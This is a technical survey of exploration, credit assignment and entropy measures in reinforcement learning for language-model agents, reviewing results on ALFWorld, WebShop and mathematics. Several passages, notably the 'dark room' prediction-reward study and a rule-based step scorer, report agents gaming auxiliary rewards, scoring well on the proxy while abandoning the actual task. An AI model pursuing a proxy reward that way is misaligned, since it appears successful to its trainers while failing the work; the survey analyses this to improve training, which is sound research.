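Comparing outcomes gives no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups in the first training iteration. They therefore used a separate, fixed model to estimate the probability that each step had made progress towards the task. They standardise these probabilities within the group and add them to the advantage, so the agent can learn from a failed attempt that a particular step, such as finding an egg the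 task requires, was useful.

In ALFWorld rooms not used in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct succeeded on 63.7% of tasks when trained with GRPO, 86.6% with GiGPO, and 92.9% with GRPO plus the step scores. The GRPO and GiGPO agents tended to return to places they had already searched. In one task that required a hot cup, the GiGPO agent visited six places and then kept revisiting them until it reached its fifty-step limit, while the agent trained with step scores finished in nine steps.

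Scoring steps can create new bad habits. In a control run, Fan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a rule that rewarded any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent learned to examine things and check its inventory, and its success rate at iteration 60 was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO. In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored below searches and the agent learned to buy less. To correct this, the researchers had to compare purchases only with each other. The result depends on how well the scores fit the task, and Fan and colleagues tested only one small policy model in two environments.

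### Reasoning can settle the action in advance

Most of these agents write some reasoning before each command. If the reasoning ends with "I should check the fridge", the next words are nearly certain to be a command to go there. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, call the resulting loss of variety *Exploration Contraction*. They measure it with *action entropy*, the average entropy over the $k$ tokens of a command:

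$$H_{\text{action}}^{(t)}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t,a_t^{(<j)})\log\pi(a\mid s_t,a_t^{(<j)})\right)$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t^{(<j)}$ is the part of the command already written, and the inner sum runs over the possible next tokens. If a five-token command has four certain tokens and one token split evenly between two options, its action entropy is 0.69/5 = 0.14. Token entropy over the whole output could still be high, because most of the output is reasoning.

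Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5 agents with and without written reasoning. On ALFWorld, action entropy was generally lower when the agent reasoned first. The table gives success rates with reasoning and then without it:

| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 72.8 → 83.6% | 60.1 → 62.8% |
| 1.5 billion, DAPO | 70.5 → 78.9% | 62.3 → 64.0% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 64.6 → 61.4% | 51.5 → 49.6% |
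| 1.5 billion, supervised | 39.7 → 19.9% | 26.4 → 12.8% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 77.6 → 86.8% | 66.1 → 72.9% |
| 7 billion, DAPO | 78.7 → 83.2% | 69.2 → 71.6% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.4 → 82.3% | 68.7 → 67.4% |
| 7 billion, supervised | 63.8 → 46.4% | 60.3 → 50.6% |

Removing the reasoning helped GRPO and DAPO in every case, hurt supervised training and made little difference to PPO. If lost exploration were the whole explanation, PPO should have benefited too, since it also learns from its own samples. Reasoning may also worsen GRPO's credit-assignment problem, because GRPO spreads one advantage over many more tokens. However, the scores with and without reasoning may not come from matched runs, since GRPO's ALFWorld scores with reasoning exactly match the averages that Feng and colleagues published.

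Measuring action entropy after the reasoning can also miss exploration. Suppose an agent's reasoning favours the fridge in half its attempts and the countertop in the other half, and the command always follows the reasoning. The measured entropy is zero, even though the agent explores both places equally. Zhang and Zhang argue that varied reasoning often leads to the same action. Showing this would require sampling the reasoning many times in one situation and counting the different commands that follow.

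### Acting before reasoning

The remedy, ActRe (Act-before-Reasoning), has two stages. In the first, the agent writes a command and then justifies it. This stage also raises the sampling temperature on the tokens where commands can differ, such as the name of the place to visit. The second stage restores the usual order, so the final agent reasons before it acts.

Zhang and Zhang compared ActRe with two simpler ways of adding variety. One doubled the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 for the whole output, and the other added an entropy bonus:

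| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 78% | 57% | 65% |
| Higher temperature | 75% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| Entropy bonus | 78% | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| ActRe | 83% | 86% | 64% | 69% |

The higher temperature probably did little because most of the added randomness went into the reasoning. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, ActRe succeeded 83% of the time. Its success fell to 73% without the first stage, 78% without the second, and 81% without the extra temperature on branching tokens. The order of writing therefore seems to matter more than the temperature. However, the published curves run to 150 epochs for each of ActRe's stages but only 150 in total for GRPO, so ActRe may also have had more training.

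ActRe is no better than leaving the reasoning out. GRPO without reasoning reached 83.6% and 86.8% on ALFWorld, about the same as ActRe, and on WebShop with the larger model it reached 72.9% against ActRe's 69%. Zhang and Zhang say that keeping the reasoning helps on unseen tasks, but their tables don't report those tasks separately.

### When correct searches become less likely

Whole-attempt credit can also damage behaviour that the agent has already learned. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied Qwen2.5 agents that answer questions by sending queries to a search engine. They found that GRPO often failed to make correct responses more likely, and sometimes made them less likely, even while the average reward was rising. They call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. For a correct response $y$, it occurs when

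$$\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(y)-\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, zero or a negative number.

The main proposed cause is that failed attempts often begin correctly. By step 140, about 60% of a 3-billion-parameter model's failed attempts started with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO penalises that search along with the wrong answer.

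Shared credit alone wouldn't make the search less likely, however. In a group with four successes and four failures, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all the successes and 60% of the failures contain the right search, the search's total advantage is still 4 − 2.4 = +1.6. Deng and colleagues' theorem explains how the search could still become less likely. The model represents similar text in similar ways, so a penalty on a failed response can also lower the probability of a correct one. The effect is strongest when the failed response was already improbable, because improbable responses produce larger updates.

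In their main example, the collapse had three stages:

1. At first, the reward rose but the likelihood of correct responses stayed nearly flat.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood fell slowly while the reward continued to rise.
3. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward fell.

Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of one update by repeatedly restoring the model, applying a single GRPO step for one question and measuring the change. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half the questions they tested. Token entropy rose before the collapse, and the agent eventually wrote nonsense. The agent lost competence rather than narrowing, so a researcher who watched only for low entropy would miss the problem.

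One proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good action less likely. It applies only to responses with an advantage of zero or more, and only if the action's total log-probability fell. The penalty counts only the tokens that lost probability. If the log-probabilities of two tokens change by −0.3 and +0.1, the total falls and the penalty is 0.3. If they change by −0.3 and +0.4, the total rises and there is no penalty. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable to at least step 500.

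The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse, which favours GRPO.

| Model | GRPO | With LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter base model gained least because it had learned to search only once per question. When Deng and colleagues weakened LLDS's protection of tokens in the final answer, the agent searched more and its average rose from 36.0% to 44.0%. The model had been capable of better behaviour, but standard LLDS had preserved its single-search habit along with its useful ones.

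### A reward for predicting the next observation

Another response to sparse rewards is to pay the agent for something it can achieve at every step. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded ALFWorld agents for predicting what they would observe next. Before each observation, the agent predicted its location, whether objects would be visible and the state of any container. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The extra reward was

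$$r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the prediction score at step $t$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The differences cancel when added up, so the extra reward over a whole attempt can't exceed 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

Agents built on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended with perfect predictions and a success rate of zero. They used all fifty steps without finishing the task, moving among familiar, predictable states. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached 34.4% success at training step 25 and dropped to zero by training step 85. The paper's title refers to the old puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

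This tiny reward had a large effect because of the division by the standard deviation. Suppose four failed attempts earn total prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.022, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Making every reward ten times smaller wouldn't change the advantages. A group that would otherwise have had no effect therefore produces a full-sized update unrelated to the task. As success becomes rarer, more groups fail completely and the pressure to be predictable grows.

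Wang's program exaggerated the effect by standardising over all the steps in a group, up to about 200, instead of over four attempts. Advantages in failed groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, and all three settings ended at 0% or 1% success.

The decisive ablation removed only the division by the standard deviation. These are average success rates over the last six checks during training of the 4-billion-parameter agent:

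| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| With the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With the reward, without the division | 51.6% |
| Without the reward or the division | 52.6% |
| With the reward and the division, without all-failure groups | 39.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no gain. Adding the reward to GiGPO, which also divides by a group's standard deviation, led to the same collapse. PPO and two other methods that don't divide by the spread within a group did not collapse. Random rewards with the same variance lowered success to 23.4%, not zero, presumably because the agent had no way to earn more of them.

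Removing the division prevented collapse but did not reverse it. When Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, the next eleven checks all showed 0% success. Token entropy rose again after the collapse, so the agent could vary its words while its behaviour stayed stuck. Wang ran most variants only once, and all the main comparisons used Qwen3 models with about a quarter of the usual ALFWorld training budget.

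In other settings too, agents can predict well without performing well. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) rewarded predictions for matching deliberately wrong observations, then shuffled those rewards among the predictions. Shuffling made next-observation predictions more accurate but lowered success on ALFWorld.

### Which design choices stabilise training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, tested the parts of these algorithms separately, mostly with Qwen3-4B. They first trained the model to imitate its own high-scoring attempts, then added a penalty for badly formatted output and a reference penalty. On ALFWorld these three additions raised GRPO's success rate by 20.7, 7.3 and 18.1 percentage points in turn. They then compared the algorithms from this common starting point:

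| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% |
| GSPO (clips whole responses) | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| CISPO (looser clipping) | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| SAPO (looser clipping) | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% |
| GiGPO | 81.1% | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | 49.6% | 46.2% | 82.4% |
| GiGPO with dynamic sampling | 60.6% | 76.8% | 86.2% |
| SAMPO | 92.7% | 77.7% | 88.9% |

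GSPO takes the geometric mean of the probability ratios over a whole response and clips the response as a unit. Agents trained with it improved steadily. CISPO and SAPO let tokens outside the usual clipping limits still influence the update. Agents trained with these methods learned faster at first on ALFWorld, but training collapsed around step 130.

The collapse came mainly from failed responses that the update had already made much less likely. When the researchers left these responses out, success on ALFWorld rose from 54.4% to 78.9% with CISPO and from 25.2% to 76.9% with SAPO. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding, on different tasks, that penalising improbable failures can damage good behaviour.

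Dynamic sampling, DAPO's way of replacing collapsed groups, lowered GRPO's score in all three environments. *ARLArena* explains that many early groups fail because of formatting errors, and that the agent learns the correct format from them. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small format penalty as it magnified Wang's prediction reward, but here the agent learns something it needs. *ARLArena* concludes that dynamic sampling works well with GiGPO, but this holds only on WebShop and Sokoban. On ALFWorld, dynamic sampling lowered GiGPO's success rate from 81.1% to 60.6%.

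SAMPO combines GSPO's clipping, GiGPO's step comparison, and dynamic sampling, and it did best in all three environments. Fresh data also helped. When the researchers collected larger batches of attempts before updating, so more of the data came from an outdated policy, GRPO's success on ALFWorld fell from 60.8% to 52.7%.

*ARLArena* judges stability by success rates, gradient sizes, valid formatting and how far the policy moves. These measures detect unstable training, but a policy that has stopped changing could pass all of them except the success rate. On ALFWorld, GRPO reached 62.4% and SAMPO reached 92.7% from the same starting model, so the model could have learned much better behaviour than it did under GRPO.

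## Entropy as a measure of exploration

Training software usually plots token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token across everything it writes. This average combines several kinds of variety, and only some of them help an agent find better actions. Researchers can therefore be wrong when they conclude, as they often do, that an agent has stopped exploring because the curve fell, or started again because it rose.

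### Words, actions and strategies

Entropy is measured in *bits* when the logarithms are to base 2. Two equally likely options have 1 bit of entropy, four have 2 bits and eight have 3. Suppose an agent looking for an egg words its reasoning in eight equally likely ways but always opens the fridge. Its output has 3 bits of entropy, but its actions have none. Another agent always writes the same sentence, then opens the fridge half the time and looks on the countertop half the time. Its output has only 1 bit of entropy, but only this agent can find an egg on the countertop.

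The action entropy that Zhang and Zhang measured would distinguish these two agents. But actions can vary without any change of method. An agent that opens the same three drawers in six different orders, equally often, has 2.6 bits of entropy over its action sequences even though it always searches the same way. In mathematics, *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a second language model to sort solutions by strategy, because token-level measures can't show whether two differently worded solutions share an idea.

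| Entropy over | Rises when | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | any part of the text becomes less predictable | whether the actions vary |
| Actions | the command becomes less predictable | choices the agent already made in its reasoning |
| Successful strategies | successes spread over more methods | how often the agent succeeds |

### When entropy falls because the agent has learned

Consider a task with two correct solutions and many wrong ones. Each of these policies has exactly 1 bit of entropy over complete attempts:

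| Policy | Success rate | Ways of succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each correct solution | 100% | 2 |
| Half on one correct solution, half on one wrong one | 50% | 1 |
| Half on each of two wrong solutions | 0% | 0 |

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates these cases with an exact formula. If $Y$ is the complete attempt and $p$ the probability of success, then

$$H(Y)=h(p)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{success})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{failure})$$

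where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the attempt will succeed. The perfect policy gets its 1 bit from variety among successes, the half-successful policy from $h(p)$, and the failing policy from variety among failures. A policy that starts with its probability spread over ten wrong solutions and ends with it on the two correct ones loses entropy and gets better.

Models also tend to be less certain of their tokens in failed attempts. The same paper reports on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with six GRPO-style methods. On questions that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, token entropy was higher in the failures for all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear for 10. Average entropy therefore falls as a model fails less often, even if entropy within successes and within failures stays the same.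 For example, if token entropy is 0.4 in failures and 0.2 in successes, the average drops from 0.34 to 0.26 when the success rate rises from 30% to 70%.

That fits Cui and colleagues' curve, which *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises as lower entropy generally going with better performance. However, the relationship does not hold between training methods. Among the 3-billion-parameter models in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy and did worse at that size, but it had the best average among the 7-billion-parameter models. Two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, so small differences between the methods mean little.

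One response is to measure variety only among correct attempts, as Fu, Lin and colleagues propose in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). They define *effective entropy* as

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Effective entropy ignores wrong answers but still mixes success rate with variety, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A policy with two correct solutions at 5% each has an effective entropy of 0.43 bits, less than the 0.50 bits of a policy with a single correct solution at 50%. Adding effective entropy to GRPO's objective raised average accuracy across six mathematics tests for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To check for variety separately, Fu and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct answers from each method and found more distinct strategies with their own method.

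### Reasoning that ignores the situation

Reasoning can also vary in ways that have nothing to do with the task at hand. Let $X$ be the situation, meaning everything in the model's context before it starts to reason, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it then writes. *RAGEN-2* starts from a standard identity:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the variety of the reasoning across all situations, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is its variety within a single situation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the *input dependence*, or how much one can infer about the situation from the reasoning.

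Suppose there are four equally common situations and four phrases. An agent that picks a phrase at random uses each one a quarter of the time, so $H(Z)$ is 2 bits. Knowing the situation doesn't help predict the phrase, so $H(Z\mid X)$ is also 2 bits and the input dependence is zero. A second agent always uses the same phrase in a given situation, and a different phrase for each situation. It also uses each phrase a quarter of the time, so $H(Z)$ is again 2 bits. But the situation determines the phrase, so $H(Z\mid X)$ is zero and the input dependence is 2 bits. Token entropy reflects variety within a situation, so it would be higher for the agent that picks phrases at random.

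*RAGEN-2* uses the term *template collapse* for reasoning that varies within each situation but hardly depends on it. That is one of four regimes, which the same example can illustrate:

| Regime | Phrases | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | four for each situation, 16 in all | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | the same four in every situation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
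| Compressed reasoning | one for each situation | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Low-entropy collapse | one phrase everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper treats diverse reasoning as the goal, but compressed reasoning may be just as good if each situation has one best action and the agent has learned it.

A small share of template text can remove much of an agent's input dependence. If the agent with one phrase per situation picks a phrase at random a quarter of the time, its input dependence falls from 2 bits to about 1. *RAGEN-2* proves that the fraction lost is always at least the share of template text, which here guarantees only a fall to 1.5 bits.

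### Estimating input dependence

Nobody can compute $I(X;Z)$ exactly for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it by *cross-scoring*. Take a batch of $P$ tasks and several pieces of reasoning from each. For every piece $Z$ from task $i$, the model computes how probable that text would have been after each of the $P$ tasks. The estimate is the average over all pieces of

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\log p(Z\mid X_i)-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(Z\mid X_j)\right]$$

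where $|Z|$ is the number of tokens. If the reasoning would suit every task equally well, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. A simpler version, *retrieval accuracy*, is the share of pieces that are most probable after their own task. Pure template text would score $1/P$, or 12.5% with the eight tasks per batch used in most of the paper's experiments.

Cross-scoring needs no second model, but it measures whether reasoning can be matched to its input, not whether the reasoning is good. An agent that copied the task description into its reasoning would score very well. The estimate also excludes command tokens, so an agent could write detailed remarks about each kitchen but always open the fridge, and still show high input dependence.

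In the paper's unfiltered runs, input dependence fell well before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. The researchers then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, reference penalties and amounts of filtering by reward variance. The Spearman rank correlation with success was +0.39 for the best version of the input-dependence estimate and between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy.

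A correlation of 0.39 is modest, since the ranking by input dependence accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking by success. Some of the correlation may come from the variance filter, which tended to raise both input dependence and success. The entropy correlations are close to zero, so they only weakly support the paper's conclusion that entropy points in the wrong direction.

Individual runs differ widely. The table covers runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban that kept different groups of attempts for training. It gives the best success rate of each run, with the two measures taken at the same step:

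| Groups kept | Success | Retrieval accuracy | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Smallest set with 90% of the reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Half with the most reward variance | 44% | 89% | 1.47 |
| At least 20% of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

Success rises with retrieval accuracy in the top three rows, but the most successful of the five runs had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the least successful had the highest. Low input dependence is a good reason to read some of the agent's reasoning, but it can't prove that the policy is frozen.

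### Entropy that erupts and subsides

In mathematics, token entropy usually falls early in training and stays low. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found a different pattern in agents. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with search, and saw entropy go through three phases:

1. **Descent.** The agent learns the required format, and probability moves from many kinds of malformed output to a smaller set of valid commands. Models that had practised the format beforehand had a much shorter descent or almost none.
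2. **Eruption.** Entropy rises sharply, and the reward often stagnates or falls.
3. **Subsidence.** Entropy falls again as the agent returns to successful behaviour, until the next eruption.

Their explanation is *gradient interference*, the effect that Deng and colleagues proposed for search agents, in which suppressing failed attempts also suppresses similar successful ones. With $g_i$ as the gradient of attempt $i$'s log-probability, Li and colleagues measure how strongly attempt $j$ is tied to the rest of its group by

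$$c_j=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}g_i\cdot g_j$$

and show that a small update changes the group's average log-probability in proportion to $\sum_j A_j c_j$. Suppose two successes have advantages of +1 and $c=1$, while two failures have advantages of −1 and $c=2$. The sum is 2 − 4 = −2, so the attempts become less likely on average, although their advantages sum to zero. The lost probability goes to outputs that weren't in the group. Valid attempts were the most likely outputs before the update, so moving probability away from them flattens the policy and raises entropy.

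On this account, eruptions also end on their own. A flatter policy samples more varied attempts, whose gradients have less in common, so penalizing failed attempts does less to lower the probability of successful ones. The policy then concentrates on successful attempts, which makes the samples similar again and leads to the next eruption.

Successful and failed attempts had overlapping internal representations in all three tasks. In a WebShop run with Llama 3.2 3B, failed attempts were more strongly tied to their groups than successful ones just before an eruption, and this difference had largely disappeared afterward. This before-and-after comparison covers only one eruption.

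Li and colleagues also show that the average log-probability of valid attempts fell during training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they sampled new attempts at each step, and the average log-probability of a policy's own samples is the negative of its entropy over complete attempts. Once nearly all attempts are valid, the fall in log-probability is therefore almost the same result as the rise in entropy. Deng and colleagues ran a stronger test by comparing the same responses before and after one update.

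The agents' text got worse during eruptions. Li and colleagues examined 1,024 attempts at each checkpoint and counted sentences that appeared more than once in a response and choices of product options that were not on the page. Both errors became more common as entropy rose, under GRPO and GiGPO. They often persisted after entropy fell, because an attempt with repeated sentences can still end in the right purchase and earn the reward. In one WebShop run with Llama 3.2 1B, the reward dropped to zero after an eruption.

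Rising entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is exploring more. Li and colleagues may be right that the varied samples help the policy recover, but they didn't measure whether the agents opened more pages or tried more products during an eruption. They did find more repetition and more invented details.

Their remedy, SEAL (Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning), trains a small classifier alongside the policy. From the model's internal state at each token, the classifier predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and its training signal pushes the representations of successes and failures apart. These are average success rates over three runs, with the variation between runs:

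| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ALFWorld | 91.3 ± 2.4% | 94.2 ± 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebShop | 67.1 ± 4.1% | 77.0 ± 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 82.2 ± 2.6% | 83.4 ± 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 77.0 ± 1.8% | 77.7 ± 1.2% |

SEAL's largest gain came from a single comparison with Llama 3.2 1B on WebShop, where GRPO ended at 0% and SEAL at 79.7%. Only this gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. SEAL also made the entropy curves smoother and reduced repeated sentences. But like GRPO, it treats every token of a failed attempt as a failure.

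### Keeping entropy close to its past average

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain unstable entropy differently in *EPO*. An agent uses the same parameters at every turn, so an update that makes it more decisive late in an episode also changes how it explores at the start. If the only reward comes at the end, early turns get no direct correction. They argue that the resulting errors build up from turn to turn, and they show a PPO run in which entropy swung widely while the reward stagnated.

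Their method, EPO (Entropy-regularized Policy Optimization), combines an ordinary entropy bonus with a penalty for straying from past entropy. For a token with entropy $H$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \kappa_l\bar H-H)+\max(0,\ H-\kappa_r\bar H)$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over all earlier training steps, and $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set the edges of the permitted range. If $\bar H$ is 1 and the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, tokens with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 both get a penalty of 0.3, and a token at 1.1 gets none. The average changes slowly late in training, so the penalty resists sudden swings but allows a gradual decline. In the run that Xu and colleagues show, entropy fell steadily from 1.2 to 0.3.

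They tested EPO on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. These are success rates after convergence on familiar kinds of task, averaged over three runs:

| Setting | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| GRPO, ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| PPO, ALFWorld, 3 billion | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, ALFWorld, 3 billion | 63.3% | 75.8% |

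The explanation doesn't account for this pattern. PPO and GRPO both use one set of parameters for all turns and received the same final reward, yet GRPO did well on ScienceWorld without EPO. Xu and colleagues suggest that comparing attempts within a group makes GRPO more stable, but on ALFWorld GRPO gained more from EPO than PPO did.

Their test of the shared-parameter idea, which gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones, is also hard to interpret. They report in one passage that entropy hardly changed at either end of the episode, and in another that it dropped too fast in the late turns. The evidence for smoothing itself is better. On ScienceWorld, success levelled off at 50–60% with the entropy bonus alone, but reached 80–100% with the full method, which also keeps entropy steady.

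### Losing ways to succeed

A policy can also become more accurate while it loses alternative ways of succeeding. To measure this, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* takes the successful attempts whose reasoning is sound, groups them by strategy and computes an *effective number* of strategies:

$$N=2^{H(\text{strategy}\,\mid\,\text{success})}$$

with the entropy in bits. Two equally common strategies give $N=2$. If training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, $N$ falls to 1.38, and the model has retained 69% of its strategies by this measure. Turning failures into successes doesn't lower $N$, and neither does settling on one wording for each strategy.

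The paper calls a large fall in $N$ *solution-mode collapse*. It reserves the term *harmful collapse* for a fall that comes with lower coverage at large $k$ or less robustness on unfamiliar problems. Coverage here means pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds. The table gives results on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, with the share of strategies retained on a separate set of problems:

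| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO, the method that drove entropy close to zero early in training, comes nearest to the definition of harmful collapse. Its single-attempt accuracy nearly doubled, but its coverage fell by 5.2 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its coverage fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. GRPO at that size also lost some strategies, retaining 94.2%, but its coverage rose slightly to 93.0%, so that loss wasn't harmful by this definition.

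The five trained 7-billion-parameter models rank in the same order by strategies retained as by pass@64. Among six 3-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.81. The samples are small and come from one model family, each method was run once, and GRPO and DAPO differ in pass@64 by only two problems out of 500, so the paper is right to call the association exploratory.

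Pass@k also rises with accuracy, so it can improve while variety shrinks, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. The number of distinct correct solutions has the same problem. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time and splits its successes evenly between two solutions. Eight attempts then yield 1.14 distinct solutions on average. If training raises the success rate to 90% but splits the successes 95 to 5, eight attempts yield 1.31. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use the probability that two correct attempts give different solutions, which in this example falls from 50% to 9.5%.

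ModeBench is a set of puzzles, planning tasks and programming problems in which a program identifies which solution an answer uses. Training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the original model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

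Much larger models show the same concentration. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was correct every time, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a reward for correctness alone is equally high however a policy divides its probability among correct answers, so by that measure the model has not converged prematurely. The lack of variety is still a drawback if users want a choice of answers, or if the model's preferred method fails on harder problems.

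Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, make a stronger argument, that losing strategies eventually destroys accuracy. They saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training for Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, including GRPO and DAPO. As a warning sign they propose

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\|\sum_i v_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient of attempt $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's token scores. MEI, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, is about 1 when these gradients are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues show, it crossed their alarm threshold of 1.013 early in training, before a final surge and the drop in accuracy. So the alarm gives advance warning, but says little about when the drop will come. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also count against a general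 version of the argument, since that model combines near-perfect accuracy with very little variety. The comparison is loose, however, because Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how attempts respond to updates and not by the solution they reach.

Keeping old solutions in training can also help accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct example of each solution the model finds and train on all the stored solutions equally often. They added this method to two algorithms and tested it on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It increased both the variety of solutions and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Replaying stored solutions also gives the model extra training on correct answers, so the increase in variety may not fully explain the higher success rate.

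## State-action coverage as a measure of exploration

Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are, but not where they lead. Coverage measures count the states an agent has reached and the actions it has tried in each. They can show, for example, that an agent searching for an object never looked in the cupboard that held it, but only if researchers first define which states to count and when to treat two states as the same.

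### Three measures

Let $N(s)$ be the number of times an agent has visited state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ the number of times it took action $a$ there. Given a set $\mathcal{S}$ of relevant states and a set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ of relevant actions in each, *state coverage* and *state-action coverage* are

$$C_{S}=\frac{|\{s\in\mathcal{S}:N(s)>0\}|}{|\mathcal{S}|},\qquad C_{SA}=\frac{|\{(s,a):N(s,a)>0\}|}{\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}|\mathcal{A}(s)|}$$

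Suppose a room has ten closed drawers, and an agent walks to all of them but opens only two. It has visited all ten locations, so its state coverage is 100%. If the relevant action at each drawer is to open it, the agent's state-action coverage is 20%. The action coverage that Schmied and colleagues measured on bandits is state-action coverage with a single state.

*Visitation entropy* measures how evenly the agent's $L$ visits are spread over the states it has reached:

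$$H_{\text{visit}}=-\sum_{s}\frac{N(s)}{L}\log\frac{N(s)}{L}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

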